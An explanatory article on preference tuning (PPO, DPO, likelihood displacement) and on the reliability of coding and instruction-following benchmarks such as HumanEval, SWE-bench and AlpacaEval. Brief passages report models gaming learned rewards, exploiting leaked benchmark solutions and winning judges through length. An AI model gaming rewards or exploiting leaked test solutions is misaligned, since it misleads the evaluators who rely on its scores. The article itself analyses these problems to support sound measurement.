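# How preference tuning changes coding and instruction-following scores, and how far automated judges can be trusted

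## What is preference tuning, and how are its effects measured?

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models. Developers take a model that can already answer questions, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, and adjust the model so that answers like the better one become more likely. The technique came into wide use after OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022 to make InstructGPT, and most chat assistants since then have gone through some version of it. Developers usually report its effect as a change in benchmark scores, chiefly on tests of programming and instruction following.

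### The order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to prompts. After SFT the model answers prompts, and preference tuning then shifts which of its many possible answers it tends to give. The training handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same order and adds a last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check.

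Comparisons are useful even though imitation already works, partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. A pair also shows how a better answer differs from a worse one, which a good answer alone does not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, found that plain SFT on the chosen answers from the preference data lowered scores on every evaluation. Preference tuning on the same data, with the rejected answers included, raised performance.

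The standard early example is InstructGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and the rankings covered 33,000. The reinforcement learning that followed used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

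### Who supplies the labels

The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model trained to predict their choices was right 72.4% of the time, and 69.6% of the time for labelers whose choices it had never seen. Human preference labels are therefore noisy even when the labelers have passed a screening test and work from detailed instructions.

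Human labeling is also slow and expensive, so many developers have another language model choose the better answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these labels scale well but may carry over the judging model's biases. Some pairs are made without judging individual answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 such pairs used for Olmo 3. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model would usually do better. In another part of the data, GPT-4.1 chose among the outputs of 23 open models.

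For programming prompts, developers can use a test suite to label the responses. They sample several programs, run the tests on each, and pair one that passes with one that fails. This method is called execution feedback, and its only subjective part is the choice of tests.

Whatever its source, a preference label records only which answer was preferred, not why or by how much. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model. It reports that in Arena Human Preference, a public set of human comparisons, the chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. A model tuned on pairs like these can learn to write better answers, but it can also learn only to write longer ones.

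### From pairs to a reward

To turn comparisons into something a model can optimise, most methods borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of one beating the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

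Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if $y_w$ scores 1 point higher, and to about 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher.

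A reward model is a network trained to supply these scores. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. Their labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred answer, $y_w$, above that of the rejected answer, $y_l$. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over two public datasets, the chosen and rejected answers averaged 17.1 and 12.1 in one and −4.2 and −8.4 in the other. The negative averages do not by themselves mean that the second dataset is worse.

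With a reward model in hand, the aim is to find the language model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and answers $y$ generated by the model in training. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning, usually the SFT model. $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers of the model in training, and it grows as the two models differ more. The number $\beta$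 controls how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd text that scores highly but that no person would like. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) notes that the penalty also keeps the model from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

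### PPO, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues maximised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The training program subtracts the penalty token by token: $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the current model makes that token than the reference model does.
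4. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer. The reward actually obtained, less this estimate, is the advantage.
5. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with a limit on how much any one update can gain by moving the probabilities further.
6. The updated model writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

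This requires running four networks (the model, its reference copy, the reward model and the value function) and constantly generating new text. Newer recipes often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. Instead, it samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. The objective above has an exact solution on paper. The best possible model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. The rescaling factor, $Z(x)$, is a sum over every answer that could exist, so nobody can compute it. But the equation also works in reverse, and expresses the reward through the two models:

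$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is that best model. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward $Z(x)$ term is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains, with the model in training put in place of $\pi^*$, is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

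$D$ is now a fixed set of preference pairs, and the other symbols keep their meaning. The fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before tuning. Its logarithm $\rho(y)$, the log-ratio, is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update.

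With $\beta = 0.1$ and a single pair, both log-ratios are zero before training, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training moves the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2, that answer is about 7.4 times as likely as before. If it moves the rejected answer's to −3, that answer is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training.

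| | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer more likely | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Chosen answer less likely | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The loss is the same, but in the last row the chosen answer has dropped to 37% of its original probability. Training has reduced the loss while making the model less likely to give the answer that the data marked as good. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability.

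Preference tuning can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, on average. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". But when they trained the same model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never". In a more realistic test, they tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

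The extent of displacement depends on the model and the data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) ran DPO for four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. With a smaller model and different data, the figure was 35.57%. In the Reddit experiment, the tuned model's summaries also got worse. GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass but only 34.7% after four. A falling DPO loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved, and developers have to test its answers separately.

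### On-policy data and checkable rewards

PPO trains on answers written by the current model, which makes its data on-policy, while DPO can use preference pairs from any source. Rafailov and colleagues described sampling both answers from the SFT model, but they expected people to reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from other models. In that case, they advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data. Developers can also run DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs.

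*3D-Properties* (2024) found that displacement was milder when both answers in each pair were on-policy. A rejected answer that the model tends to write starts with a higher probability, so that probability takes longer to fall to almost zero, and the chosen answer's probability can rise higher in the meantime.

Training signals also differ in what they measure. A preference label compares answers and records a person's or a model's judgement. A checkable reward applies to a single answer, and a program computes it by checking whether a number matches the known solution or code passes its tests. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO can use this kind of true reward directly, without a reward model. Published coding results often do not clearly separate the two kinds of signal. A PPO run with unit tests as its reward uses the same algorithm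 as InstructGPT but involves no preferences, while DPO on pairs of passing and failing programs is preference tuning with the tests as labeler.

### Preference tuning in current recipes

Preference tuning is still used, although checkable rewards have taken over much of the work since 2024. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical modern recipe as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and its developers' earlier Tülu 3 both follow that order, with checkable rewards in the last stage. The Olmo 3 developers also tested whether the DPO stage helped. Reinforcement learning gave consistently better results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model, and the full sequence did best overall. DPO is used for small models too. The recipe in *Limite 1B* (2026) includes one pass of it over roughly 18,000 pairs, after distillation from a larger model and before further SFT and reinforcement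 learning.

Chang and colleagues trained their model with SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning, most of them with rewards from programs, before a final stage of preference tuning against a learned reward model. They put preference tuning last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and a late stage leaves the model less time to game it. They chose on-policy reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would act on the model's own answers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes scoring answers with fixed rules and two types of reward model in the same stage. Training also included human-written answers as examples of style, because purely model-driven training drifted towards verbose, formulaic prose.

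These are mostly open recipes, and the largest companies publish much less about theirs. A finished model's benchmark score reflects every stage it went through, so isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the model just before that stage with the model just after it.

### Running the program or asking a judge

To score code, the evaluator runs it. A benchmark such as HumanEval supplies problems with tests, and the score is the share of problems whose tests the model's program passes, called pass@1 if the model gets one try. Open-ended instructions have no such tests, so a benchmark such as AlpacaEval shows an automated judge two answers, one from the model and one from a fixed baseline, and reports how often the judge picks the model's answer, which is the model's win rate. Tests don't measure style, and they catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. Anything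 can affect a judge's choice, including an answer's length or its place in the prompt, and a win rate is a tally of preference labels, the same kind of signal that the tuning used. The two methods can rank models differently, if only because they measure different abilities. Chang and colleagues' finished model solved 76.4% of the problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, against 59.6% for GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer had built from the same base model. But on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, where a judge decides, Chang and colleagues' model had a win rate of 53.0%, against 60.3% for GLM-4.5-Air.

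## What does a HumanEval score measure?

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, alongside Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. They wrote every problem by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a docstring, a plain-English description that often includes examples. The model writes the rest of the function. The evaluator runs it on tests the model has not seen, 7.7 per problem on average, and counts the problem as solved only if every test passes.

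One of the problems looks like this in outline:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Sum the odd numbers that sit at even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1])  ->  12
    """
```

Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are at even positions and add up to 12. A correct answer needs only one line: `return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)`. Codex solved it on about 17% of attempts. Its success rate was 90% on a problem that only required adding 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% on one that required unscrambling text whose letters had been rearranged within groups of three.

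Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly because wrong programs from Codex often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

### Several attempts at one problem

A model that samples its answers at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all the tests. The evaluator generates $n$ programs for a problem, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes

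$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then averages over the problems. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ programs out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ that all fail. The fraction is thus the chance that a random group of $k$ contains no working program.

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass. Then pass@1 is $1 - 7/10 = 0.30$. Of the 252 ways to pick five programs, 21 include only failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252 = 0.92$. Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler formula $1-(1-0.3)^5$, which gives 0.83, is biased. They generated 200 programs per problem to reduce the variance of the estimate.

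Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests, but a person asking for code usually has no tests with which to pick out the working program. Later studies often report only pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token and so produces a single fixed answer. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of preference tuning for code, is one example.

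### How much a difference in scores means

With 164 problems, one problem is worth 0.6 points. That is the smallest difference two greedy pass@1 scores can show, but the uncertainty is much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample from all the similar problems that somebody could have written. A different 164 would have given a different score, and the standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary:

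$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $N$ is the number of problems. At 70% this comes to 3.6 points, which makes the usual 95% interval about 7 points either way. Greedy decoding doesn't remove this error. It makes the score repeatable on these 164 problems, but says nothing about how the model would have done on others.

If two models each score around 70% on separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, about 5.1 points. But researchers normally test both models on the same problems, and models tend to find the same problems hard. An easy set then raises both scores, and much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In symbols,

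$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual problems. With $\rho = 0.5$, the error falls from 5.1 points back to 3.6. A model and its preference-tuned version have most of their training in common, so $\rho$ should be higher still.

McNemar's test is a simple exact test for pass-or-fail results, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains in terms of fixes and breaks. A fix is a problem that only the new model solves, and a break is one that only the old model solves. The test ignores all other problems. It computes the probability of a split between fixes and breaks at least as uneven as the observed one, assuming the models are equally good and so fixes and breaks are equally likely.

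A model might solve 115 problems (70.1%) before tuning and 123 (75.0%) after. If tuning fixed 14 problems and broke 6, the p-value is 0.12, and chance remains a plausible explanation. If it fixed 9 and broke 1, the p-value is 0.02. Both cases produce the same two scores, so readers can't run the test when a paper reports only the scores.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference in HumanEval scores must be to be significant at the 5% level, for models that score about 50%. The threshold is 11 points, or 8 if the two models' results are paired by problem. If the evaluator also averages many sampled answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points can be enough. A gain of 3 or 4 points from one greedy run is therefore weak evidence on its own, although the same gain across several models and benchmarks would count for more.

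### What the tests miss

A program can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT solution to a HumanEval problem that asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python type that does not keep order. On HumanEval's test inputs the output happened to be sorted, so the program passed.

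They built HumanEval+ to catch such errors. ChatGPT wrote about 30 test inputs per problem, and a program repeatedly altered these to produce about a thousand more. To pass, a model's code had to produce the same output as a reference solution on every input. The average number of tests per problem rose to 764, from 9.6 by their count. They also found faults in 18 of the original reference solutions, one of which rejected December 31 as an invalid date.

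GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the new ones, which means it solved 20 fewer problems. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking changed too. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored below ChatGPT on the original tests, with 71.3%, but above it on the new ones, with 67.1%.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is a similar benchmark and often appears next to HumanEval. As *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes it, it has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests, according to *DolphCoder* (2024). Wu and colleagues list scores for several open models before their own tuning:

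| Pass@1 (%) | DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 75.6 | 83.5 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 71.3 | 78.7 | 53.0 |
| MBPP | 75.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| MBPP+ | 62.3 | 69.0 | 62.9 |
| BigCodeBench, full set | 43.8 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| BigCodeBench, Hard subset | 15.5 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.6 | 15.3 | 24.1 |

These models score 4 to 9 points lower on HumanEval and 10 to 14 points lower on MBPP with the stricter tests. A program that passes all 764 tests may still be slow, insecure or hard to read.

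BigCodeBench uses more realistic tasks. A HumanEval function rarely needs anything beyond basic Python, whereas BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks require calls to many existing libraries, as everyday programming does. In one version, the one used in the table, the model completes a function from a detailed docstring, and in the other it works from a short instruction. The Hard subset has 148 problems, fewer than HumanEval, so one problem changes the score by 0.7 points. At a score of 15% the standard error is about 2.9 points, and the three models in the table are indistinguishable on this subset.

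### Contamination

A model may also have seen the test problems during training, which researchers call contamination. Chen and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by writing new problems, but then published them on GitHub. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways a benchmark can enter training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. Fine-tuning datasets may include near-copies of its questions. Some developers may add the questions on purpose to raise their scores. The usual filters look for matching runs of words, so they can miss a paraphrase.

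In a study of preference tuning, test problems that leak into the fine-tuning data matter most. Problems that leaked into pretraining raise the scores both before and after tuning, since both models share that pretraining. They may hide a real gain, because the model already solves them before tuning. But if the preference data contain near-copies of HumanEval problems, only the tuned model's score rises, and the increase looks like an improvement in programming.

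LiveCodeBench addresses contamination by collecting problems from programming contests and recording when each one appeared, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training cutoff. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of research on generated code, Kadam (2026) notes that models from DeepSeek and OpenAI did worse on problems published after their cutoffs. However, the latest release of LiveCodeBench, version 6, stops at April 2025, so it has no post-cutoff problems for models trained on later data.

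EvoEval instead consists of HumanEval problems rewritten by a language model, for instance by adding requirements or combining two problems into one, so that a memorised solution to the original no longer fits. The rewritten problems are also public, however, and can leak into training data too.

In the table above, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat scores 22 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval but 9 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Contamination could produce that pattern, but so could other differences between the models. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat is a chat model and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a base model. The LiveCodeBench problems also go back to May 2023, so Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the newer model, may have been trained on more of them.

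### HumanEval in 2026

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that HumanEval scores have risen from single digits to more than 95%. The benchmark no longer separates strong models. Kadam found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96.4% on HumanEval+ and Google's much smaller open model Gemma 4 31B scored 96.1%. On problems from contests held after July 1, 2026, later than either model's training data, Claude scored 69.8% and Gemma scored 27.7%.

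Even a change in score is hard to interpret when the score is near the maximum. Kadam applied techniques for improving code to both models, and most lowered the HumanEval+ score, by up to 11 points for Gemma. None made a measurable difference on the new contest problems, although the error there was about 6 points either way, so smaller losses could have gone unnoticed. Contamination may explain the mismatch, if the techniques disrupted memorised answers. Or the scores may have fallen because a model that already solves 96% of the problems can lose far more points than it can gain.

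Leading laboratories have largely replaced HumanEval with other coding tests. According to Kadam, the ones they reported most at their 2026 model launches were Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a command line, and DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in real code repositories. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are now used mainly for comparison with earlier work.

SWE-bench Verified, the first widely used successor to HumanEval, has run into the same trouble. Its 500 tasks require fixing reported problems in real software projects, and the best score reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it in February. The company audited tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce the official fix or the exact problem details for some tasks. OpenAI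 recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but another audit found that models were exploiting leaked solutions on that benchmark too. Their scores dropped substantially once the auditors removed the leaks.

DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch and checked solutions with purpose-built tests. An independent judge disputed the outcome in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-bench Pro. But DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the sampling error is still large. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 75% and 77% in Kadam's runs, where the 95% interval for the difference between two setups of the same model was about 4 to 7 points either way.

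Academic research on preference tuning still relies on the older benchmarks. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, used HumanEval+, MBPP+ and EvoEval for models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. A practical reason is that models of that size often score well below the maximum on HumanEval+, as the table shows, while DeepSWE is probably too hard to show much change in them. Even Gemma 4 31B solved only 15.5% of DeepSWE's tasks.

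## What does an AlpacaEval score measure?

An AlpacaEval score measures how well an automated judge rates a model's answers to everyday instructions against those of a fixed baseline model. Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval in 2023 while developing Alpaca, an early open instruction-following model, because human comparisons were too slow and expensive to repeat after every change. A run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10, according to its documentation.

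### From 805 instructions to one number

The model under test answers 805 instructions, which the developers collected from five existing datasets. Most are short, such as "How did US states get their names?" An evaluation program pairs each answer with a stored answer from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the instruction and the two answers in random order and outputs a single token naming the better one. The program records the probability the judge assigned to the tested model's answer as the preference for that instruction. The win rate is the average of the 805 preferences, expressed as a percentage.

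A win rate is therefore the average of the judge's preferences, which can differ from the share of instructions on which the model wins. If the preferences on three instructions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the win rate is 50%, although the judge favours the model's answer only once. A score of 50% means parity with the baseline.

An AlpacaEval score also depends on the baseline and the judge. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% in the first version of AlpacaEval, which compared models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Its win rate was 23.6% in version 2, which replaced both the baseline and the judge in January 2024. Changing the judge alone can matter almost as much as tuning. In *RainbowPO*, a comparison of DPO variants, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) scored the same DPO-tuned Llama-3-8B model with two judges. Its win rate was 42.3% with GPT-4 Turbo and 58.0% with Llama-3-70B.

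### One model, three lengths

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could raise its win rate just by writing more. Several models answered the 805 instructions three times: with no added request, with a request to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The columns marked "controlled" show the win rates for the same answers after the length correction explained below.

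| Win rate (%) | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Normal, raw | Normal, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when the prompt asked for detail. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. But one extra sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 14 points and moved Claude 2.1 from level with GPT-4 to well ahead. A developer whose preference data favour long answers could get a similar increase from tuning without making the answers better.

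### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction from three terms:

$$\hat f(x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m(x)-\ell_b(x)}{s_m}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi_m\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

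Here $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted preference for model $m$ on instruction $x$, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The model term $\theta_m$ reflects how good the model's answers are compared with the baseline's, apart from length. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m(x)$ and $\ell_b(x)$, and $s_m$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function limits its input to between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_m$ is the weight of length in the judge's preferences for this model. The term $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ describes how much that difficulty affects the model's chances.

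The fitting program estimates $\gamma_x$ once, from many models together. It then fits the other three numbers separately for each model, so that the predictions match the judge's preferences as closely as possible. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the older scores unchanged.

If the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction without that term:

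$$\text{WR}_{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m + \psi_m\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is zero, $\phi_m$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length contributes 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The predicted preference is $\sigma(-0.4+0.61) = \sigma(0.21)$, or 55%. Removing the length term gives the length-controlled figure, $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. Under this regression, then, the judge slightly favours the model's answer only because it is longer. If the answer were instead one standard deviation shorter, length would contribute −0.61 and the predicted preference would be 27%, but the length-controlled figure would still be 40%.

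The result can still be interpreted as a win rate because the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline changes the score to 100% minus its original value. Dividing a win rate by answer length would break both properties.

### How well the correction works

In the verbosity experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and Mixtral's hardly changed. The correction reduced the effect of verbosity much less for Claude 2.1, which still gained 12 points between the concise and detailed versions, compared with 15 without the correction.

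A score that ignores length is useful only if it also reflects what people prefer. Dubois and colleagues checked this against Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by having visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The voters may also be swayed by superficial features, but the site was the largest public source of human comparisons at the time. The researchers compared the two rankings of 38 models using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The length correction raised it from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so chance could explain it.

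A correlation of 0.98 is also easier to reach when the models differ widely in ability. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, looked only at 20 leading models and found a correlation of 0.92 for the controlled win rate. It was 0.88 when they also adjusted the human votes on harder prompts for length and formatting. Researchers who study preference tuning usually compare several versions of one small model, which may be even closer in ability.

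The length correction changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel AI's DPO-tuned Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places as its score went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Among the leading models, open models trained with human feedback fell the most places. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, though it doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately.

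Controlled scores also have sampling error. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the standard error was about 0.8 points for the controlled win rate and 1.5 for the raw one. A one-point difference between two tuned models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even without counting possible variation between training runs.

### What "the same length" assumes

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that length could still change the length-controlled score. Researchers at Meta and New York University used DPO to train a Llama-3-8B model to obey word limits. When they varied the limits in the AlpacaEval prompts, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At 29%, it scored about the same as Mistral Medium, a much stronger model on the leaderboard, and at 23%, about the same as the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

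The paper argues that many instructions have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and where the answer will appear. The length-controlled win rate uses the length of GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers as its reference, but those answers don't establish how long an answer should be.

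The judge never sees the equal-length answers that the score describes, so the regression predicts its preferences from the answers that exist. This prediction relies on the causal assumption that length affects the judge separately from quality. But one answer may be longer because it includes a necessary step that the other leaves out, and removing the effect of length then removes some of the credit for that step. If a model tends to write more on the instructions it handles best, the regression will overestimate the effect of length. If nearly all the model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the regression has few equal-length pairs to learn from, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the formula.

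Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit the assumption. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the bad answers were all very short, the regression attributed their losses to length, and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. The final method penalizes large values of $\phi_m$, which reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%. That is still more than three times the raw win rate, although ordinary models are unlikely to produce such answers.

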